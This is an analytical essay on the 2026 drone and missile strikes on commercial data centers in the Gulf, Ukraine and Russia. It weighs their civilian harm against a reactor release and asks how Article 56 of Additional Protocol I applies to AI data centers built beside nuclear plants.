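On March 1, the day after the war with Iran began, Amazon said that "objects" had hit its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and caused "sparks and fire." About 60 of its cloud services in the region failed, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. By March 3, Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud division, had confirmed that drones "directly struck" two sites in the Emirates and that a strike near a third site, in Bahrain, had damaged equipment there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Iran attacked Amazon's sites in Bahrain again later in March and in April.

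The ride-hailing app Careem and the payment apps Alaan and Hubpay reported outages. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank and Emirates NBD, two large banks, had trouble with their call centers, according to EMARKETER's *Drone attacks on Middle East AWS facilities disrupt UAE digital services, fintechs*.

CSIS calls the disruption extensive, while Fortune (2026) calls it localized and limited. Both can be true because Fortune was comparing the strikes with earlier AWS failures that had stopped services around the world. Those failures involved software, where an error can spread to every building that runs the same program, whereas a drone damages only what it hits. Customers in the Gulf could therefore lose a great deal while customers elsewhere noticed nothing.

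Cloud companies plan for the loss of a building. AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, clusters of buildings far enough apart that a single fire or flood should not stop them all. A customer can keep copies of its data in two zones. If, for illustration, each zone had a 1 percent chance of a long failure in any year and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing in the same year would be 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. That calculation no longer applies when an attacker hits several zones in one raid, because the failures are then linked. Iran's drones disrupted all three of Amazon's zones in the Emirates, as well as its region in Bahrain, which customers might otherwise have used as a backup.

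At the end of April, Amazon expected repairs to take several more months and had stopped billing customers in the region, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). On September 15, more than six months after the first strike, it told customers that some of their data was gone. According to a copy of the notice on StatusGator, a website that tracks outages, Amazon could not restore anything "hosted exclusively" in one of the three Emirati zones and was still trying to recover material from the other two. Most customers had already resumed work in other regions from backups or from copies that had stayed accessible. Amazon did not disclose in the notice how much data was lost or whose it was. The Bahrain region was effectively offline, according to Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026).

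Government agencies, banks and healthcare providers often have to keep their data inside the country by law, so some could not legally restart their services on Amazon's working servers abroad. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* concludes that they had to endure a longer outage. Data residency rules made the harm worse for some of the institutions that civilians most need. This part of the harm is the easiest to prevent, because a government can allow emergency copies of data abroad before a war begins.

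### Russia's strikes on Ukrainian data centers

On September 23, a Russian strike cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. Russian attacks late that month damaged at least six data centers, according to *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026). By October 8, Russia had damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight companies, according to *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (Meduza, 2026).

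The household figure is the clearest measure of civilian harm in any of the three episodes, but it may include harm from damage to more than data centers. The attacks also hit infrastructure belonging to Kyivstar and Ukrtelecom, two of the country's largest telecommunications companies. A household loses its connection when an attack breaks the local network, even if every data center still works. The figure covers only fixed lines, so some of these households may still have had mobile internet.

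*Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation* (Morales, 2026) reports that Ukrainian companies responded by moving data abroad. The government had done the same with its core systems in 2022, so Ukraine was better prepared for the attacks than most countries.

### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex

Ukraine attacked three of Yandex's six Russian data centers within four days.

| Date | Site | AI supercomputers there | Result |
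|---|---|---|---|
| Night of October 7–8 | Sasovo, Ryazan region | Two | Fire; complete shutdown |
| October 9 | Kaluga region | None reported | Part of the equipment disabled |
| October 11 | Vladimir | One, called Galushkin | Complete shutdown |

The three sites have a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts, roughly a ninth of Epoch AI's estimate for Amazon's AI campus in Indiana. Losing much of it still disrupted daily life across Russia. People had trouble using email, ordering taxis and food, and paying with Yandex Pay. More than a dozen outside services that rented Yandex's servers also reportedly failed, including retailers, internet providers, an online psychotherapy service and the Russian part of TikTok. According to Meduza, users reported problems at Russian Railways and T-Bank after the first strike alone.

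Yandex Cloud had about 64,000 customers in mid-2026, but it has not said how many lost service. After the Vladimir strike, it advised customers not to rely only on switching between parts of its own cloud. This was sensible, since three of its data centers had failed within days of one another, much as Amazon's zones had failed together in March. Yandex also arranged for three competitors to take in affected customers, and changed its terms of service so it would not be liable for failures caused by drone strikes.

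One of those competitors was VK Cloud. By October 23, drones had also hit a server farm belonging to VKontakte, the social network run by the same company, according to Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026). Nothing indicates that customers who had moved from Yandex had data at that server farm. But a backup with a domestic competitor offers little safety if the enemy is attacking data centers throughout the country.

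On October 14, Ukrainian drones hit Russia's largest data center, according to KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*. The Council on Foreign Relations reports a strike that same week on a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building. The two reports may describe the same attack. Destroying an unfinished data center causes no immediate loss of service, because nobody depends on it yet. Attacking a data center before it is finished therefore harms fewer civilians than attacking it afterward, and the same is true of a reactor.

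The damage to Russian AI is uncertain. Yandex has not disclosed whether the strikes damaged its three supercomputers. Russia could not easily replace their A100 chips, which come from the American company Nvidia. But the Council on Foreign Relations expects little effect on the global AI race because Russia, according to a university close to the Kremlin, is three to five years behind the United States and China.

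The last step of the escalation ladder in MAIM is a physical attack on a rival's AI data centers. The Yandex strikes resemble that step, but they are a poor test of the proposal because Ukraine was already at war with Russia and had no reason to fear that Yandex was about to build superintelligence. Ukraine therefore did not have to decide whether stopping an AI project was worth starting a war.

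### How many attacks there have been

The Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS), a British charity that studies the environmental damage from wars, conservatively estimated in *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) that there had been 27 attacks on data centers by October 17, 2026. On October 27, it noted that more had taken place since October 17. In early December, 27 still appears to be the latest public total, but this isn't evidence that the attacks stopped. Experts quoted in October expected repairs in Russia to take months or years, so some of the damaged sites are probably still out of service.

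Besides the strikes on Amazon, Ukrainian companies and Yandex, the total includes strikes in Tehran. American and Israeli forces hit at least two data centers there, according to civil society reports that SMEX cites, and one of them was reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guards.

SMEX describes the March strikes as the first deliberate attack on commercial data centers in an armed conflict. Government data centers had been attacked earlier, and Microsoft reported in 2022 that Ukraine's were among the first targets of Russian cruise missiles. In 2026, by contrast, armies repeatedly attacked data centers that private companies ran mainly for civilian customers.

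Sabotage may also be spreading beyond the war zones. On October 18, somebody reportedly tried to set fire to a data center in Vilnius, Lithuania, and some claimed that Russia had commissioned it. CEOBS thinks the more likely target was equipment for Starlink, the satellite internet service, so the incident is weak evidence of a campaign against data centers in Europe.

### The reasons attackers gave

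Iran said the Amazon strikes had a military purpose. Ten days after the first strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim broadened the threat to American companies that had supplied technology to the Israeli military. It listed around 30 sites linked to Google, Microsoft, Palantir, IBM, Nvidia and Oracle, and argued that Iran had more legitimate targets now that the conflict was becoming an "infrastructure war." A missile hit Bank Sepah's data center in Tehran on about the same day.

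The ordinary rules on targets require an attacker to judge what a particular building does, and this argument goes well beyond that. Iran nevertheless kept making such threats. In mid-October its security chief warned that data centers in the Gulf and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if fighting resumed.

Russia also gave a military reason for the strikes, saying that Ukraine's armed forces used the data centers and that Ukrainian military intelligence used one of them. But its Defense Ministry called the strikes "a forced digital detox." Ordinary users are the ones who go through a digital detox, so the joke fits poorly with the claim about military intelligence and implies that the ministry saw the civilian outage as a purpose of the attacks, or at least as a welcome result.

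President Volodymyr Zelensky justified Ukraine's attacks as retaliation. "We always respond in kind," he told reporters after the Sasovo strike, adding that Russia had attacked Ukrainian data centers and was still doing so. Antoniuk does not report Zelensky claiming that the Russian army used the Yandex site, which would have been the more conventional legal defense. Ukraine may also have had economic and technological motives. *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) describes the attacks as part of a wider campaign against infrastructure that Russia's biggest businesses need, which had not previously included their data centers. CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026) instead emphasizes Russia's plans for artificial intelligence. Zelensky also suggested that the strikes had reduced the activity of automated accounts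 on social media, but others soon disputed this.

Reporters also asked Zelensky that day about a Russian strike on the town of Pryluky that killed 29 people, five of them children, and another on Kramatorsk that killed more than 30. He said Ukraine would respond to those attacks too, but would never target children. He therefore treated sparing children as a duty whatever Russia did, while sparing data centers depended on Russia's conduct. A rule that depends on the other side's conduct can still restrain both sides, as in the repeated game between two rivals, but it gives no protection once one of them has attacked.

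### How other governments reacted

The Gulf countries that Iran attacked condemned the strikes as violations of their sovereignty, stressed that they were not taking part in the war, and claimed a right to defend themselves. They were responding to the whole campaign, which hit homes, hotels, airports and energy plants as well as data centers, and their objections would apply equally to a strike on any other building.

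No government appears to have argued that attackers should have spared these buildings because they were data centers. Zelensky came closest in September, when he said of Russia's strikes that "ordinary life is simply a target." But he was appealing to the general protection of civilians, and two weeks later Ukraine was itself attacking Russian data centers. SMEX, a civil society organization, did call for data centers to be off limits.

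Several governments had a direct reason to complain because their citizens lost Yandex services, but none seems to have issued a prominent condemnation. They may have considered the targets legitimate, wanted to stay out of the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, or thought the disruption too small for a diplomatic protest.

The attackers' openness is better evidence that there is no established norm. No government appears to have defended hitting a running nuclear power plant, but Iran, Russia and Ukraine all publicly defended attacks on data centers. Iran had ignored well-established rules elsewhere in the war, so its openness proves little. Ukraine's openness is more informative because Ukraine depends heavily on European support and has strong reasons to avoid condemnation in Europe, yet its president confirmed the Sasovo strike within a day.

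Officials and experts have mostly responded by trying to make data centers harder to destroy. Russia's digital development minister said he was working with the Defense Ministry on ways to protect Yandex's sites. Mehdi Paryavi, a UN adviser who founded a data center think tank, called for a complete overhaul of how Europe develops its AI infrastructure (Kitson, 2026, *UN adviser says AI data centres now major military targets*). In the Gulf, the British operator Pure DC paused investment after damage to one of its Emirati sites, and the Emirates is reportedly reviewing plans for Stargate UAE, a huge AI campus that Iran has threatened by name. These responses are reasonable for people who expect more attacks and do not count on a norm to prevent them.

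### Smoke, diesel and batteries

Damaged data centers may also release pollution. CEOBS warns that the risks are poorly understood, that many data centers are in populated areas, and that coverage of the 2026 attacks focused on lost services. It includes a photograph of smoke from the Yandex fire rising behind blocks of flats. No one seems to have published measurements of what people near any of the damaged sites breathed, so the lack of reported poisonings is weak evidence that the smoke was harmless.

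The contents of a data center suggest which hazards to look for after a strike. Lithium-ion batteries, which keep servers running until the generators start, can set one another alight and give off toxic gases, including hydrogen fluoride. Older lead-acid batteries contain lead and sulfuric acid. Burning cables and circuit boards produce acidic smoke and soot. Cooling systems may hold water mixed with glycol, and refrigerant gases that can break down into toxic compounds in a fire. Water used to fight the fire can carry some of these substances into drains and rivers.

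Diesel is probably the largest store of flammable material at a data center. Even in normal use, backup generators emit nitrogen oxides and fine particles, which harm the lungs, according to NASP's *The Environmental Cost of Data Centers*. A strike that cuts outside power could expose people nearby to more of this exhaust, because the site may run its generators for days. A strike could also set the fuel tanks on fire or spill diesel into the soil.

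The Anthropic site with plans for 238 diesel generators would hold roughly 4.6 million liters of fuel (238 × 800 × 24), assuming that each generator produces 3 megawatts, burns about 800 liters an hour at full load and has enough fuel for a day. A fire that consumed all of it would be a serious local disaster, but a single large tank at an oil depot can hold more than ten times as much.

Pollution gives governments a reason to keep AI data centers away from homes, and attackers should include it when they estimate civilian harm. But it is a weak basis for special protection, which even refineries and chemical plants lack.

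### Whether damage could make an AI system dangerous

An attack that damages a data center's chips or power supply normally stops the AI models running there rather than making them hazardous. A model is a very large set of stored numbers, and it does nothing until chips run it. When Yandex's servers failed, its voice assistant, Alice, reportedly stopped working in some homes.

Even the slightest disruption at an AI data center can have long-term consequences for training, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*. But developers save copies of an unfinished model at intervals and return to the latest one after a failure, so the usual result is lost time. Damaged equipment could also corrupt a model without developers noticing, or an attack could disable the systems that monitor AI agents running elsewhere, but these possibilities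 are speculative. Published accounts of the 2026 strikes describe no case in which damage made an AI system dangerous.

### Deaths, injuries and lost services

Nobody has publicly linked a death or injury to a service outage caused by these attacks. The strikes on the buildings also appear to have hurt few people, if any. The fire at Sasovo injured no one, and Yandex said none of its employees were hurt at Kaluga. The missile that hit Pryluky the same week landed on a five-story apartment building.

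The loss of services may still have harmed civilians. Healthcare providers were among the Gulf customers that could not move their data abroad, and a delayed test result or missed appointment can harm a patient without anyone tracing the harm to a drone. To measure this, investigators would have to compare deaths and treatment delays at affected hospitals with those at similar hospitals that kept their systems, and nobody seems to have done so for 2026. SMEX warned that hospitals could be left without patient records, but it was not reporting an actual case.

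The known harm consists mainly of lost money, time and data, much of which would not count in the proportionality test.

The effects reached other countries. On the first day of the Gulf strikes, customers in Bahrain reported failures that came from Amazon's zones in the Emirates. The Yandex strikes disrupted apps in Central Asia. But according to Virginia Tech's *Expert* (2026), the strikes on Amazon did not threaten American data centers or their users, although they depend on the same company.

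The harm to civilians depended more on commercial ties than on distance. An outage affects the damaged data center's customers and the people who rely on them, whereas fallout from a nuclear plant affects whoever lives downwind. A farmer in Kazakhstan who never uses a taxi app would not have noticed the Yandex strikes, but a Russian speaker on the other side of the world might have lost an email account.

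### Comparing the harm with a reactor release

The table below compares what could follow a large radioactive release like the one at Chernobyl (left) with what is known about the 2026 data-center strikes (right).

| | Large release from a reactor | Data-center strikes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Bodily harm** | Radiation sickness at very high doses; cancers years later | No deaths or injuries publicly traced to lost services |
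| **Reach** | Wherever wind and rain carry the material, up to thousands of kilometers | Mostly customers in the same country and its neighbors |
| **Duration** | Weeks for iodine-131, decades for cesium-137 | From hours to more than six months |
| **Reversibility** | Crews can clean some land, but much of the material stays in the environment | Customers with backups recover; data with no other copy is lost |
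| **Foreseeability** | The kind of harm is well known, but its size depends on the damage and the weather | Outages are almost certain, but their consequences are hard to predict |

A release of radiation from a reactor would clearly do more bodily harm than a strike on a data center, and its effects would probably spread further and last longer. But no attack has ever caused such a release, so the table compares a possible disaster with actual events. The drone strike on Barakah released no radiation, while some Amazon customers permanently lost data when drones hit the company's data centers. In 2026, the strikes on data centers probably disrupted more civilian lives than those on or near nuclear power plants. A norm based on radiation protects people from a danger that is unlikely in any one attack but could be enormous, whereas one based on service loss would have to protect them from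 a smaller harm that is nearly certain.

Whether the damage can be reversed depends on what the attack destroys. A company can restart a service within hours if it has working copies elsewhere. Replacing the equipment takes longer and may be impossible for a country under sanctions, as with Nvidia chips in Russia. Data loss can be permanent, so it can outlast the radioactive iodine from a reactor. But the owner can prevent that loss by keeping a copy in another country, whereas people downwind of a reactor have no similar way to protect their land.

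Foreseeability is the least settled of the five. Brian Levine, a former American cybercrime prosecutor, told Bloomberg Government that it is hard to know how many things would stop working if an AI data center failed, because companies are building AI into almost every app and platform. An attacker could have used this uncertainty as an excuse in March, but the excuse became less convincing as the attacks continued. After the failures in the Gulf, any government that attacked a large commercial cloud could expect banks, payment apps and transport services to fail. By October, Ukraine had also seen how Russia's strikes affected Ukrainian internet users.

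An attacker still cannot easily foresee the harm that would matter most under the law, such as the death of a patient at a particular hospital. Given the evidence from 2026, governments can no longer plausibly claim that an attack on a data center affects only its owner, but nobody has yet shown that such an attack causes the kind of injury that led them to write a special rule for nuclear power stations.

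## Reactors built beside data centers

Article 56 restricts attacks on nuclear power stations, and on military objectives at or near them, when an attack may cause a release of radioactive material and severe civilian losses. A data center that contains nothing dangerous could therefore gain some protection from a reactor next door.

### Data centers near reactors

Amazon owns a data center campus next to the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, whose two reactors can generate about 2,500 megawatts. In June 2025 Talen Energy, the plant's main owner, agreed to supply Amazon with up to 1,920 megawatts through 2042, for this campus and other sites in the state. Amazon had first planned to take electricity directly from the plant, but the 2025 agreement moves delivery to the public grid. In Russia, the state company Rosenergoatom runs a data center designed for 48 megawatts near its Kalinin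 nuclear plant, which has four reactors of about 1,000 megawatts each.

On October 14, 2026, Ukrainian drones struck another Russian data center near a nuclear plant, the one Sberbank is building in Balakovo, close to a four-reactor plant. The data center was due to open in early 2027 with some 120,000 servers, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia's largest Sberbank data center* (2026). The attack on the city killed one person and damaged homes. Kommersant reported that, according to the regional governor, all of Balakovo's infrastructure was working normally.

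The Russian technology site CNews described the data center as next to a giant nuclear plant. But The Insider places the explosion in an industrial zone with a conventional heat and power plant, a local grid facility and a railcar factory, so the reactors may be several kilometers away. Photographs suggested damage to a hangar about 200 meters from the data center. The hangar may have been a target too, but a 200-meter miss at a data center that shared a fence with a reactor could hit equipment that keeps the core cool.

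For the next several years, most data centers beside a reactor will probably be beside one that has run for a long time. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) reports that nuclear plants often take ten to twenty years to develop and that only five small modular reactors, a newer and more compact type, were operating. Older plants hold a lot of used fuel, so an attack on one could release more radioactive material. Article 56 gives a data center beside an unfinished reactor no protection until the reactor starts up.

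### An attack on one campus

Suppose a country has a 1,000-megawatt reactor that has been running for ten years. An AI data center 500 meters away draws 600 megawatts from it, and the other 400 go to the public grid. The army uses 60 of the data center's megawatts to pick targets for air strikes, and civilians use the other 540. Sixty megawatts can power at most 600 of the 72-chip racks in today's AI data centers. The enemy wants to stop the army's targeting system. Both countries have joined Additional Protocol I.

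The army's use of the data center makes it a military objective. The enemy then has to consider how a strike on it could cause the reactor to release radioactive material. A missile could miss and hit the reactor, or the blast could break power equipment that the two sites share. The data center would also stop drawing electricity, leaving 600 megawatts that suddenly have to go elsewhere. If the operators have to shut the reactor down, they will need power to cool its core when the attack may have cut the outside supply.

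Drones have disrupted Russian reactors without hitting them. In August 2025, drone wreckage set fire to an auxiliary transformer at the Kursk plant, and operators halved the output of a 1,000-megawatt unit, according to S&P Global (2025). Radiation levels did not change. At the Novovoronezh plant, air defenses shot down about eight drones, but debris damaged the main switchgear, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Drones damage Novovoronezh NPP switchyard*. Operators disconnected three units from the grid and cut them to less than half their capacity. If air defenses shot down drones attacking a data center, debris could likewise fall on the equipment of a reactor beside it.

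A larger raid is also more likely to hit something the reactor needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each drone has a 2 percent chance of doing so. A raid by eight drones then has a 15 percent chance of at least one such hit (1 − 0.98⁸), and a raid by 50 has a 64 percent chance. Most such hits would release nothing, because the plant's diesel generators should take over. But "may cause" is a low threshold, so the attacker would have to consider what happens if the generators fail.

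The Protocol does not specify how likely a release must be, or how close a data center must be to count as near. Firing a single small missile at the army's hall would probably be permissible if the reactor had been shut down for years and had several power lines, but sending dozens of drones at a data center beside a running reactor probably would not be.

### Whether military AI computing removes the protection

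Under Article 56, a reactor loses its special protection if its electricity gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. A separate exception sets the same conditions for military objectives near the reactor, so a data center there loses its protection if its computing gives that kind of support and an attack is the only feasible way to end it.

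Military AI computing could easily be regular, since an army may pick targets every day. A single training run probably would not qualify.

On the ICRC's reading, as Zeith and Giorgou explain it, whether the support is significant depends on how much difference it makes to the army's operations. The army in the example uses only 6 percent of the reactor's output, but those 60 megawatts could be decisive if commanders have no other way to find targets in time. They could be unimportant if commanders can switch to another site within minutes.

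Directness is the least settled condition. Choosing targets is part of a military operation, so a data center that does this arguably supports the operation directly. Training a model for later use looks more like the work of an arms factory, which Zeith and Giorgou exclude. The reactor is one step further from the fighting than the data center, because its electricity only runs the chips. But if that step made the support indirect, the exception would never apply, because electricity always has to run some machine before it helps an army. The delivery route may also matter, since a private line to a military computing hall is easier to call direct support than a public grid. If the Pentagon used the Susquehanna campus, Amazon's move to grid delivery would therefore strengthen the case for protecting the reactor.

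Governments may also weaken their own case for protection. An American executive order of May 2025 told the Department of Energy to begin designating AI data centers linked to its sites as critical defense facilities, where appropriate. The United States has not joined the Protocol, and a domestic label does not determine what a building contributes to a war, but an enemy would still cite the label to justify an attack.

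The reactor's strongest protection is the requirement that attacking it be the only feasible way to end its support for military operations. The enemy could instead bomb the data center, disable its software or cut its power line. Cutting the line might not work at once, because the data center has diesel generators, but the enemy could wait for them to run out of fuel or attack them as well. Destroying the reactor might also fail to end the support, because an army that can rent computing abroad does not depend on any one power station. According to Just Security, Israel's Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, reportedly stored intercepted phone calls and ran an OpenAI language model on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands. Microsoft announced in September 2025 that it had disabled services the unit was using, so this support ended without an attack.

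The data center is less protected by the attacker's having alternatives, since bombing it may be the only way to stop the army's system. The table applies the rules to three possible uses of the campus.

| Army's use of the data center | Is the data center a military objective? | Does Article 56 restrict a strike on it? | Could the reactor lose its special protection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No need, since the ordinary rules already forbid the attack | No |
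| Occasional training of military models | Yes, during the training or if the army plans more | Yes, if a strike may cause a severe release | No |
| Daily choice of targets | Yes | Not if a strike is the only feasible way to stop it | In theory, but the enemy would almost always have another way |

An enemy would most want to destroy the data center in the last row, and Article 56 protects it least. But the ordinary rules still apply, and under them the contamination expected from a strike beside a large running reactor could rule out most attacks even after the special protection lapsed. Countries outside the Protocol, such as Israel and Iran, would be restrained mostly by those rules from the start.

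The middle row covers data centers that contribute enough to military action to be military objectives but not enough to meet the exception in Article 56. This category could be fairly large. Just Security notes that, according to the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, an object can become a target even if its contribution to military action is indirect, whereas the Article 56 exception requires direct support.

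### The defender's duties

The country that owns the campus must also try to keep military objectives away from the reactor and, as far as feasible, away from civilians.

A civilian data center beside a reactor does not breach these duties when it opens, because it is not yet a military objective. It can become one once the army starts using it. The easiest precaution is to keep military work off the campus, since an army can usually run its software elsewhere but the reactor cannot be moved. Governments could write this into contracts before a war because, as Klonowska and Schmitt argue, peacetime decisions about data centers may determine the risks civilians later face. Beside a reactor, those civilians include people in the path of any fallout, who may live far from the campus and use none of its services.

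Amazon already makes self-contained modular data centers for the Pentagon to use in places with little infrastructure. Keeping all military and civilian systems apart is harder. McKenzie and Massingham, in a paper published by the University of Queensland's law school, point out that the two share some cables, systems and radio frequencies. This overlap is a good reason not to demand complete separation everywhere, but it hardly excuses an army that chooses a site beside a reactor when others are available.

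The American armed forces are inviting commercial data centers onto their land. According to Gramegna (2026), in *Pentagon Plans AI Data Centers at Military Bases Across Multiple Branches*, at least a dozen installations had opened to developers by July 2026, but only two deals had gone beyond proposals. One site, at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, is about an hour's drive from the nearest community, while a parcel elsewhere is half a mile from civilian housing. Dugway is the military's main range for testing chemical and biological defenses and weapons. An accident there could be dangerous too, but Article 56 would not restrict an attack on the data center, because weapons testing ranges are not on its list.

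A defender that leaves military work beside a reactor may have to shut the reactor down. Dienelt, writing on Völkerrechtsblog about Ukraine, suggests that the duty to take precautions could require this. A shutdown lowers the danger as the fuel cools, but it also cuts off the electricity that was the reason for putting the data center there.

A nuclear plant's air defenses are protected from attack only while they defend the plant alone, so a battery that also defends a military data center 500 meters away could lose this protection. Its crew would often have no time to work out which building a drone was heading for.

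The reactor's computers need to be separated from the data center's, as do the buildings. Lasley's *Commingled Nuclear and Cyber Facilities* (2025) studies governments that develop cyberweapons on the same network as their nuclear work. Lasley would require them to divide the network, install firewalls and control access, among other precautions. On an AI campus, this would mean keeping the reactor's control systems off any network that the data center uses.

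Lasley expects a cyberattack to be the least harmful way to disable a shared site, but the attack could spread beyond it. Stuxnet, a computer virus discovered in 2010 and aimed at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, infected computers in many countries. About 41 percent of the infections were outside Iran.

### Whether the reactor is a shield

An enemy could object that a country has put its military computers beside a reactor to make them too dangerous to bomb. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq reportedly parked two fighter jets beside the ancient temple at Ur. The United States did not attack the jets, but Defense Secretary Dick Cheney said Iraq would be responsible if bombs meant for them damaged the temple. Lasley takes the objection furthest, applying the same reasoning to a government that hides cyberweapons behind a nuclear facility. Lasley argues that the attacker may target the weapons and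 that any collateral damage to the nuclear facility "would be acceptable."

That conclusion goes too far. The ban on shielding does not cancel the attacker's duties to civilians, including people downwind who had no say in where the army put its computers. Article 56 restricts attacks on military objectives near a power station even when the defender was wrong to put them there. Lasley also accepts elsewhere in the article that Article 56 still applies to a nuclear site that has become a military objective, so an attack must not cause severe civilian losses. The temple is a poor comparison for a reactor because destroying it would not have spread contamination to neighboring countries.

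Article 56's special protection might not apply to Lasley's main example, the Idaho National Laboratory. The laboratory develops reactors and, according to Lasley, malware, but its reactors are mainly for research and testing, and Article 56 covers power stations.

Companies can credibly answer the charge of shielding by saying that they chose these sites for electricity. According to Guerra and Khlaaf, AI companies hoped to obtain 5 to 50 gigawatts of additional power by 2028. A large reactor unit produces about one gigawatt. A data center beside an existing plant can avoid some of the wait for new supply. The ban on using civilians as shields depends on the defender's intent, and a company that signed a power contract in peacetime probably did not intend to deter an attack.

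Electricity is a less convincing reason for an army to use the site. If the army moved its targeting system to the campus after the war began, even though other data centers had room, the need for electricity would not explain the choice. The defender would have a duty to reduce the danger even if its motive were innocent. The attacker would still have to take into account the people a radioactive release might harm, whatever the defender's motive.

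### What the reactor protects

A reactor protects a neighboring data center only against attacks that may cause a serious release of radioactive material. A tank factory on the same plot would get the same protection, while an identical data center 100 kilometers away would get none. The protection would shrink if the reactor shut down permanently and its owners removed the fuel. It does not depend on what the chips do for the public or for AI research, so it is not a protection for AI data centers as such.

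Being beside a reactor would also be a bad basis for a rule protecting data centers. If governments treated data centers beside reactors as safer from attack, companies and armies would have a reason to build more of them there, whereas MAIM's supporters want data centers in remote places where a strike would harm few bystanders. Every military data center beside a reactor gives an enemy a reason to send weapons toward the reactor. If the enemy attacks anyway, people nearby face a radiation danger that a data center alone would not pose.
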